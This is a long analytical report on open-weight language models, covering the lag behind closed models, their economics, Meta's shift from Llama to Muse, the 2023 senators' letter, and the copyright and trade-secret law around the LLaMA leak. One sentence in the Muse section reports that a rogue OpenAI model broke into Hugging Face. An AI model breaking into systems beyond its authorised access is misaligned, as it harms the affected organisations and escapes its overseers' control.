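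| Period | Closed model | Open model that caught up | Months taken | Average days between leading releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–24 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 | 213 |
| 2024–25 | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 | 120 |
| 2025–26 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 51 |

The time taken halved only twice, which is weak evidence of a trend, and the leading companies were also releasing models faster. Dividing the months taken by the time between those companies' releases gives between two and three releases in every period. By that measure, the open developers sped up about as much as the leading companies did.

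In June 2026 the company Doubleword playfully extrapolated such trends. Its *Prediction* (2026) fits a straight line to the lag on a single benchmark and extends it until the lag reaches zero, on 3 December 2026. The company then warned that one benchmark gives an incomplete picture, and repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on the day of the supposed tie. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also calculated that Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. These figures don't show the gap shrinking steadily.

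The true gap is probably larger than most of these numbers. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, which outsiders can't include in comparisons.

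Even so, a lag of three to ten months supports Sernau's view that technical advantages don't last. "Nothing stays secret forever," Cloutier and colleagues wrote, noting that developers can also train on a competitor's model outputs. Researchers also still take knowledge with them when they leave. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues left in August 2026 to start their own company with money from Google, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

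### Licences and control

Sernau was right that hobbyists could ignore Meta's licence more easily than companies could. Hobbyists were already using the leaked weights while businesses waited for a model they could use legally. He went too far in calling LoRA files independent of the licence, which also covered what people built from the model. He expected the hobbyists' advantage to fade as unrestricted models improved, and it quickly did. Epoch lists many of the strongest open models of 2026, including Kimi K2.6, as free of restrictions on use.

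His claim that control is a fiction holds only for abilities that open models already have. A company achieves little by stopping customers from writing spam with its model if a free model writes spam just as well. But someone who wants the newest abilities has to wait until an open model catches up, and that delay matters most when the abilities are dangerous.

Computer security is the clearest case. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in this field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

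The institute, known as AISI, calls the gap "a preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools without the safeguards. It had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in two closed models. People can repair a great deal of software in six months if they use the time. But with a gap that short, a company can't rely on private weights as a permanent solution, so Sernau was partly right.

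### Who gained from open models

Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" because people were building on its design, and he compared its position to Google's with Chrome and Android. This was a reasonable guess in spring 2023, when nearly every new project began with LLaMA. But a language model is much easier to replace than a phone's operating system. The tools people made for LLaMA soon ran other companies' models, so their free labour also helped Meta's competitors.

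Most of those who benefited later were Chinese. Mozilla looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, and found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, so these figures are weak evidence of what the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly prefer. Meta, meanwhile, had changed its strategy, and its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed.

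DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open model that worked through problems step by step like OpenAI's o1, and share prices fell sharply. Cloutier and colleagues think the reaction was out of proportion to R1's usefulness and claim that nobody did economically valuable work with it, which is surely an exaggeration. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 the first open models that can do much of the coding work Anthropic's customers pay for.

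Sernau was right that the leading companies would face competition from open models. He had written about ordinary people with a good laptop and a free evening, but much of the competition came from well-funded companies with large computing clusters.

### Why customers still pay

Sernau asked who would pay for a restricted Google product if a good free alternative existed. Many people pay for restricted products from other companies. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $17.0 billion for the third. OpenAI was bringing in about $50 billion a year at the end of November.

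These sums don't quite refute him, because he was talking about free models of comparable quality, and open models are still somewhat worse. In Mozilla's figures, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a set of professional tasks, so graders should prefer its work about 63% of the time. That advantage is modest on any single task, but a firm with highly paid staff may pay more for a model that saves them some corrections.

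Quality is only part of the explanation, though. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they had chosen. Their reasons were that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work and that Anthropic had built better products around its model, such as the coding tool Claude Code.

Running a model with free weights also costs money, because someone has to rent the chips, keep the system running and make it secure. When Mozilla asked developers what made open models difficult, 27% named the cost of computing and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Many customers therefore pay a company such as Fireworks to run open models for them. Fireworks was processing 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, about twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled in March.

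Once customers are paying for computing either way, a closed model can compete on price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compares the strongest model available at each cost per task. In June 2026 an open model was the best choice at 41% of the budgets considered. By the end of October that share had fallen to 3%, because closed developers had released better cheap models. The next releases could shift the balance again just as quickly.

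Customers have gained from this competition. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model of about GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of 60 in under four years, or roughly a factor of three each year. Open models account for only part of that drop, because chips also improved and models became more efficient. Open models don't guarantee low prices either. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

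### A short lead and a profitable business

Sernau treated having no lasting secret as nearly the same as having no business. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) traces the moat metaphor to Buffett, who told readers in 1999 to judge a company's advantage by "above all, the durability of that advantage". A three-month lead isn't durable by that standard, but a company can earn a lot in three months and spend it on the next lead, which is close to what Hassabis had in mind. Google's own difficulties are evidence for this. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, closed developers that were also supposed to lack a lasting advantage.

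Renewing the lead is expensive. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 but lost $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter and no growth in annualized revenue over two months. People at OpenAI blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and customers who hadn't increased their spending. These results show the risk to a company whose newest model doesn't extend its lead.

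Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments are spread over years, but Williams estimates that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover the money. Meanwhile, customers who find its prices too high can switch to an open model that is a few months behind.

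## How US senators and Meta responded, 2023 to 2026

Sernau thought Meta had gained more than anyone from the leak of its model. A month after his memo came out, two US senators accused Meta of carelessness and asked why it had let people download the weights at all. Six weeks later, Meta offered its next model, Llama 2, to almost everyone. It kept publishing weights until 2025, replaced Llama with a closed model in April 2026, and started publishing weights again that August.

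### The senators' letter

Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and called the spread of the weights regrettable but predictable.

They conceded to supporters of openness that open access helps more people find and fix a model's weaknesses, and that researchers with the full model can do work that is hard to do with a closed system such as GPT-4. They also worried that a few large companies would dominate AI if no one else had the best models.

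But the senators thought that companies could, for now, prevent abuse more effectively with models kept on their own servers. ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and that it appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment.

The senators were right that Meta should have expected a leak, given how many people it was sending the files to. Their criticism of the testing was less fair, because Meta's researchers had measured bias, toxic language and truthfulness, and had published some unflattering results. But those tests measured how the model behaved, and Meta had published nothing about what might happen if strangers got hold of it.

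The senators had little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA. They mentioned people using it to automate Tinder conversations and Stanford taking down its Alpaca demo. Alpaca is a poor example because Stanford had Meta's permission to use the weights and chose to close the demo.

The letter ended with nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had tracked the use of LLaMA for fraud on its own platforms. They asked for any takedown notices Meta had sent. They also asked whether Meta had a policy on which models were too capable to publish, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts.

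Another question was why Meta hadn't kept the model on its own computers and let researchers use it through an API, which would have let their programs send it text and receive its answers. This would have prevented the leak, because nobody outside Meta would have had files to copy. But researchers couldn't have examined the weights or shrunk them to run on a laptop, and they could have fine-tuned the model only in ways that Meta allowed. The senators had praised research that depends on having the full model.

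### The charge of intimidation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that the letter was "a threat made to open source" and an example of the "politics of intimidation". He acknowledged that the senators weren't proposing a regulation, but he heard an "or else" in their questions. He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models or do business with their developers, which could restrict those models without any new law.

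Some people suspected that OpenAI had influenced the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified before the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and supported calls for a new AI regulator. William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now", though he didn't want to feed conspiracy theories. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was as frightened of open models as it had once been of Linux. Neither man offered evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft had influenced the letter.

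Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, made a more useful argument. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but he didn't consider its release an unacceptable risk, because it was weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than the models EleutherAI had already published. He thought governments should usually regulate how people use a technology instead of who can get it. He pointed out that Abu Dhabi's 40-billion-weight Falcon model was better than LLaMA and free to download, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. The Falcon comparison was a good argument in June, but Falcon wasn't yet available when LLaMA leaked in March.

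Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together led the RedPajama project, said that spammers wouldn't bother with language models because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, and he was probably right about bulk spam. The senators' example, however, was a scam aimed at one family, and a convincing personal message takes a scammer much longer to write.

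Thierer had some reason to say the senators were pressuring Meta, since they reminded the company that it was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law. But asking a company how it assessed a risk is an ordinary part of a legislator's job. The senators didn't tell Meta to stop sharing models, and their questions didn't frighten the company.

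Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. That week he told employees that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. Meta doesn't appear to have published a reply to the senators' nine questions, though it may have answered them privately.

### Whether the leak changed Meta's mind

Several people involved in the decision to open Llama 2 later described it to Goldman. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to keep the first model among researchers "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". LeCun recalled that he and other leaders were surprised by how many people wanted the leaked model. Some of those people told them that Meta could create an entire industry by opening it. For example, a law firm could train its own specialised version, and a healthcare company could check that its use of patient data met US privacy rules.

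These messages went to LeCun, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, who began holding weekly calls about what to do. LeCun and Joelle Pineau wanted a wide release because they expected outsiders to help improve the model faster and more cheaply. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something people were used to getting free, and what its legal position would be if someone used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg consulted people on every side and then, according to LeCun, said, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

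Clegg's and LeCun's statements are good evidence that the leak influenced the decision, but they aren't neutral. Both men were speaking in 2024, when Llama was a success and Meta was promoting itself as the champion of open AI, so it suited them to say that they had listened to developers.

Meta had also favoured openness long before the leak. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its work, and Zuckerberg assured him that it already gave away its platform software. Meta later gave away PyTorch, which became one of the most widely used tools for building AI models. LeCun's scientists in Paris had wanted an open release before LLaMA leaked. Meta was also badly behind OpenAI and needed a way to attract developers.

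Pineau's change of position is more informative because she stated her earlier view at the time. In April 2023, a month after the leak, she told VentureBeat that many people would have been happy for LLaMA to be totally open, but "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today". The leak alone evidently hadn't persuaded her, but by the summer she was arguing for a wide release of Llama 2. She may have been reassured by several months without an obvious disaster, or by the safety training Meta gave Llama 2's chat versions.

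Zuckerberg was already leaning towards openness in June. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Meta was mainly discussing how to open the next model. He thought that current models were too limited to be very dangerous and that releasing them was the best way to get feedback on safety. If AI became superintelligent, he said, Meta would have to reconsider.

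The March leak therefore probably made the open release happen sooner, though Meta might well have opened a model eventually without it. After the leak, executives who were nervous about openness had a much harder time arguing that an application form was a safe compromise, and Meta also knew how many people would use an open model.

### The Llama 2 licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, "free for research and commercial use". The leak had already made the first model's weights easy to get, so the biggest change from LLaMA's licence was permission for commercial use.

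Llama 2's licence still had restrictions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. Goldman describes this as mainly a way to deter Meta's big competitors. The licence counted users on the day of the release, so a start-up that later grew past the limit could keep using the model. The licence also banned people from using Llama 2's output to improve other companies' language models, much as OpenAI's terms did. Meta dropped the ban a year later.

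Llama 2 was less open than the leaked model in one respect. Meta had listed the sources of LLaMA's training text but didn't do so for Llama 2, so people could download the weights without knowing what data they would need to rebuild them.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accused Meta of "polluting" the term. Clegg compared the complaint to people insisting that only vinyl counts as good music and said that nobody owned the words. The dispute was also about who could use the models, because the initiative's definition doesn't let a licence exclude particular users, and Meta's licence excluded its largest competitors.

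### Why Meta gave Llama away

In July 2024, *Open Source Is the Path Forward* gave Zuckerberg's business reasons for releasing Llama openly. Apple and Google had spent years setting rules for Meta's apps on their phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed AI as well. He argued that Meta, unlike companies that sold access to their models, would not lose money by giving its models away. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of Databricks, thought Zuckerberg was giving away the core technology so that no competitor could monopolise it.

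Zuckerberg also argued that open models were safer. More people could inspect them for faults, and he thought people should judge the models' dangers by what they add to information already available through a search engine, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*. If everyone had similar models, he wrote, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, replied in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use Llama too. Greater computing power also doesn't guarantee safety, since a hacker needs to find only one weakness the defenders missed.

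By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. "At the end of the day, the community needs Llama models," he said. The supply of those models depended largely on Zuckerberg, who controlled about 61% of Meta's voting shares and had made the decision about Llama 2 himself.

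### From Llama to Muse

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, again with downloadable weights, and many developers were disappointed. Meta had advertised a high ranking on Chatbot Arena, but it had entered a specially tuned version, not the one people could download. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley" and that Meta then hired a new team of researchers.

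In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning very powerful AI that helps people pursue their own goals. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but he warned of new safety concerns and said Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, treated this as a change of policy. The letter was consistent with what Zuckerberg had told Fridman two years earlier, although nobody had shown that Meta's models were now close to superintelligence.

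The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without public weights. By August, The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* described Llama as apparently "heading towards retirement".

Meta then partly reversed itself on 10 August by publishing the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that runs on a home computer with one graphics card. In *Meta launches open AI model*, Davison (2026) reports that it came under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit commercial use or the size of the user's company. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg criticised the idea that AI was too dangerous for anything but "an extreme concentration of power".

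One motive was competition from China, whose companies had taken Llama's place among open models. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented American open models as essential to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. Customers had also become more interested in open models. After a rogue OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face that summer, the site defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

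Zuckerberg now also defended distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "protect the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". This is close to the old hacker argument for free information, but Llama 2's licence had prohibited much the same thing when others wanted to learn from Meta's model.

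### Which Muse weights are public

As of late 2026, people can download two Muse models. The larger is Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, more than twelve times as many as the largest LLaMA, though the model uses only 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights fit only if each takes up no more than about ten bits, so people running the model at home depend on the same kind of compression that first let LLaMA run on laptops.

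These are the main steps in Meta's policy:

| Model | Date | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers only | Non-commercial research |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Public | Commercial use, with the 700-million-user limit |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Public | Commercial use, with the same limit |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld | – |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
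| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Public | Meta's own licence, with "limited commercial terms" |
| Muse Wonder | Autumn 2026 | Withheld | – |

Muse Wonder is a stronger model than Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with a recent podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta's policy now resembles that of Google, which releases the weights of Gemma but not Gemini.

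Meta may also have a commercial reason. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that giving Llama away didn't undercut Meta's revenue because the company wasn't selling access to it. Meta now has its own API for developers, and anyone who runs Muse Spark Open elsewhere has less reason to use that API.

Meta has also developed a policy on dangerous models, which the senators had asked about in 2023. Meta says it tested Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and the model met its thresholds for release. It also gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. But since users can undo that training, a release is safe only if the model isn't too dangerous without it.

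### Depending on one company

Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI was important but didn't want Meta to be its main supplier. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open. Meta's record supports his worry. Zuckerberg may sincerely believe in openness, but Meta opened its models when it needed developers, kept its best one, Muse Spark, closed after Llama 4 failed, and returned to open weights when Chinese companies were winning those developers over.

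His promise of stronger oversight doesn't solve this problem. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. That may let them stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model, but it doesn't let them require Meta to publish a safe one.

Developers who relied on Llama could keep using the models they had, since Meta can't recall published weights. But they could no longer expect a better version, which is a serious loss when models go out of date within a year or two. The 2023 leak couldn't protect them from that, because it gave them only one model, and Meta had to pay for each successor and decide whether to share it.

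Users of open models were better protected by having other suppliers. When Lambert made his estimate in 2024, most of them would have had no obvious replacement if Meta had stopped releasing open models. By the time Meta withheld Muse Spark, they could switch to models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, and by October they could also choose Large 4, a trillion-weight model from the French company Mistral. Those companies could also stop releasing open models, but they are unlikely to all stop at once.

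## Who owns a set of weights: takedowns and legal claims, 2023 to 2026

In the spring of 2023, Meta asked hosting companies to remove leaked copies of LLaMA, claiming that it owned the copyright. As of December 2026, no court has settled whether a developer owns the copyright in a model's weights, so that claim may have been wrong. Meta doesn't appear to have sued anyone over the leak. Its licence and trade secret law gave it a fair claim against whoever leaked LLaMA, but a weak one against the thousands of people who downloaded it later.

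### The notices to Hugging Face and GitHub

Meta used the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. A copyright owner sends a website a notice identifying material that a user has posted without permission. If the site removes it promptly, the owner generally can't sue the site for damages, so most sites remove it first and let the sender and the user settle the dispute afterward. Nobody checks beforehand whether the sender owns a copyright.

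Meta contacted Hugging Face on 6 March, three days after the 4chan post. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced one of Meta's requests on the affected project's page. He asked both the user and Meta to respond there, "if possible publicly". Meta missed some copies on the site, and Alpaca-LoRA was using one of them a week later.

A contractor called OpSec Online sent Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) to GitHub on 20 March, targeting llama-dl, Shawn Presser's download page. The page contained only a script that fetched the weights from his mirror, so OpSec accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property. This was reasonable because the DMCA also lets owners demand the removal of links to infringing copies.

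By then, hundreds of GitHub users had copied Presser's page. OpSec wrote that it had reviewed a representative number of the copies and believed that all or most infringed in the same way. GitHub accepts such a statement when there are more than 100 copies, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories, including Presser's.

OpSec identified Meta's property only by giving the URL of the blog post announcing LLaMA. It stated under penalty of perjury that it was authorized to act for the owner of a right that was "allegedly infringed". It didn't have to explain why copyright would cover billions of numbers produced by a training run.

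### Presser's counter-notice

A user who thinks a takedown is wrong can send a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the company then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner has gone to court.

Presser published a draft dated 31 March. A language model evidently wrote it, because it follows an instruction to argue that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data, and it has bracketed blanks for his name and address. The draft argues that most of LLaMA's training text was in the public domain, that the model had learned facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and that the weights were a functional product of mathematics. It also appeals to the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression if there is practically no other way to express the same idea.

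The public-domain argument was wrong, because authors still own the copyright to most web pages that anyone can read. It was also irrelevant, since people can own a new work that they make from unprotected material. The argument about function was much better, and legal scholars have since made a more careful version of it.

Presser did file a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't protect the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarises a Business Insider report. GitHub restored the material, and Meta took no further action, although it could have asked a court to settle the dispute. It is unclear whether Presser sent the language model's draft or an improved version.

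Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that Meta eventually gave up on takedowns as copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. They think developers probably have no copyright in their weights. Lemley was then one of Meta's own lawyers in a copyright case about LLaMA. He later dropped the company as a client, as he explained in WIRED's *‘Neo-Nazi Madness’*.

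### Whether weights have an author

US copyright protects only works with a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office wrote that a person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. A federal appeals court confirmed the human-author requirement in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture.

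Meta's engineers chose LLaMA's design and its training text, but the training program set the weights. The Copyright Office compares someone prompting an image generator to a customer who gives an artist instructions but isn't the author of the painting. Henderson and Lemley think the control involved in training a model is similarly distant, or even more so.

The best argument that weights can have an author is that authors often leave the details to a machine. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photograph can have an author, even though a camera produces the image, because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. Meta's researchers also made many choices that affected the weights, such as how much of the training text should come from Wikipedia and how much from books. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question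 whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make someone the author of the weights.

The comparison with photography is imperfect because a photographer has a particular picture in mind and arranges the scene to get it. Meta's researchers wanted a model that predicted text accurately and scored well on tests, and they would have accepted any other set of 65 billion numbers that worked as well. A developer who carefully trained a model to write in a particular voice might have a better claim to the weights.

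Copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, however original. The weights specify which calculations a computer does, so they look more like part of a machine than like a novel, but so does ordinary software, which copyright protects. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court held that this protection covers even the ones and zeros that a computer runs and people can't easily read. LLaMA's downloaders also copied entire files, whereas many defendants in disputes about software functions copied only the parts they needed to make their own programs compatible.

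Henderson and Lemley answer that the ones and zeros of an ordinary program are a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas weights are not translated from anything a person wrote. This seems right, so Meta's claim depends mainly on whether a court would accept training as a form of authorship.

Meta could instead claim to own the weights as a compilation of the training data. A compiler can own an original selection of other people's material, but in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory, however much work it had taken. US law also lacks the separate right that EU law gives to databases that were expensive to make. Collecting whatever is on the web and filtering it automatically involves little creative selection, and the weights don't resemble the training data.

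This argument would also be risky for Meta. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* points out that if weights are a compressed form of the training text, the people who own that text may have rights in the weights. European courts have disagreed about whether weights contain copies of training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion's weights didn't store copies of the pictures used to train it. On the Munich court's view, someone who shares a model could be infringing the rights of songwriters or novelists even if the developer has no rights in it.

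Meta almost certainly owned the code it published with LLaMA. But it had released that code under a licence that let anyone copy it, and llama.cpp soon gave people another way to run the weights.

In August 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* noted that there was still no settled precedent and considered weights unlikely to qualify for copyright. This prediction is reasonable, but a judge might be reluctant to rule that anyone may copy a product that cost millions of dollars to make.

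### Trade secrets after a leak

Almost any information can be a trade secret, even if it has no author, as long as it is valuable because competitors don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights that a company keeps on its own servers fit this description well, so NovelAI probably had a good trade secret claim against whoever stole its image model.

Meta's claim was weaker because it had sent LLaMA to so many outsiders. A company can share a secret and keep its legal protection if the recipients have a duty not to disclose it. Meta's licence prohibited transfers, which suggested such a duty, but a defendant would have quoted the licence's loosely worded permission to "distribute" the material.

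If LLaMA was still a trade secret on 3 March 2023, the person who posted it could be liable for disclosing it, and so could some of the people who passed it on. Under US law, someone who acquires or discloses a trade secret can be liable even if they never signed anything, provided they knew or should have known that it came to them through a breach of duty. Presser knew that the link he found belonged to an approved applicant.

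But trade secret protection ends once the information is generally known. A California appeals court dealt with a similar leak in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). In 1999, people posted a program called DeCSS, which could unlock films on DVD, and others quickly copied it around the world. The industry asked for an order against people republishing it. The court refused because the industry hadn't shown that there was still a secret to protect. It added that a brief or obscure posting might not have destroyed the secrecy.

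Thousands of people probably had the LLaMA weights within a few days of the leak, and news sites were explaining where the files had come from. Someone who downloaded them in April 2023 would therefore have had a strong defence against a trade-secret claim, even if they knew about the leak. The leaker could still owe Meta damages for making the secret public. This gives people who spread a leak an awkward incentive to copy the files quickly, because doing so makes later copying legally safer.

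Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, so it would not have stopped the developers of OpenLLaMA, who trained new weights on similar text.

### What the licence could enforce

Approved applicants had to accept Meta's licence to get LLaMA, and US courts usually enforce online terms if a user has clear notice of them. If llamanon was an approved applicant, Meta probably had a case for breach of contract.

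Someone who downloaded the torrent had no contract with Meta. As Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." A copyright owner can sue a stranger for copying, but a company with only a contract generally has to sue the person who broke it. It can sometimes also sue an outsider who helped or persuaded that person to break it. It would be hard to show that Presser did either, because the files were already on 4chan when he found them.

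Even an approved recipient might have had a defence called pre-emption. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, and contract claims come under state law. If Congress has left a set of numbers free for everyone to copy, the argument goes, a company shouldn't be able to take that freedom away by posting a licence. Courts disagree about how far this goes:

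- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the maker of a database of telephone listings sued a buyer who had ignored a ban on commercial use. The court enforced the ban, even though copyright might not have protected the listings, because a contract affects only the people who agree to it.
- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), a lyrics website sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The site didn't own the songs, and the court held that copyright law overrode its claim.
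- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the company behind Twitter sued a business that had collected users' public posts. The judge rejected the claim because X was trying to create a private copyright system over material that it didn't own.

LLaMA's licence looks most like the one in *ProCD*, since it also restricted commercial use of material that copyright might not protect. Henderson and Lemley think such restrictions have a better chance of being enforced than terms that ban competition, because they resemble a requirement to pay for commercial use. By their reasoning, Llama 2's ban on using its output to improve competing models was the weakest of Meta's terms.

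Winning a lawsuit might not have gained Meta much. The leaker may have been a student with no money, and no judgment would have removed the weights from other people's computers.

Presser faced a different risk for using someone else's download link. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which prosecutors had charged Aaron Swartz, prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. Henderson and Lemley think that protects people who misuse a model they obtained lawfully. But the link contained an access key that Meta had issued to another person, so using it was closer to using a borrowed password. Meta could have made this argument about downloads during the two hours before it closed the link, but not about the torrent, which didn't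 involve Meta's computers.

### Books3 and the charge of hypocrisy

Meta's copyright notice to GitHub against Presser attracted ridicule because the company had itself trained LLaMA on other people's books without permission. One of its training sources was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that Presser had compiled in 2020 from Bibliotik, a private site for sharing pirated e-books.

Meta disclosed in its LLaMA paper that it had trained the model partly on Books3. Books3 and a collection from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly out of copyright, together made up 4.5% of the training mix. In August 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got a major host to take Books3 down, but by then many people had copies of it, as they did of LLaMA.

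Plagiarism Today reports that many people noted the irony, including the lawyer Franklin Graves. The criticism of Meta's attitude is fair, but its two positions can be legally consistent. Meta argued that it had used the books to make something very different from a book. Presser had passed on exact copies of LLaMA so that people could use it as LLaMA. A court could accept Meta's copying and still object to Presser's.

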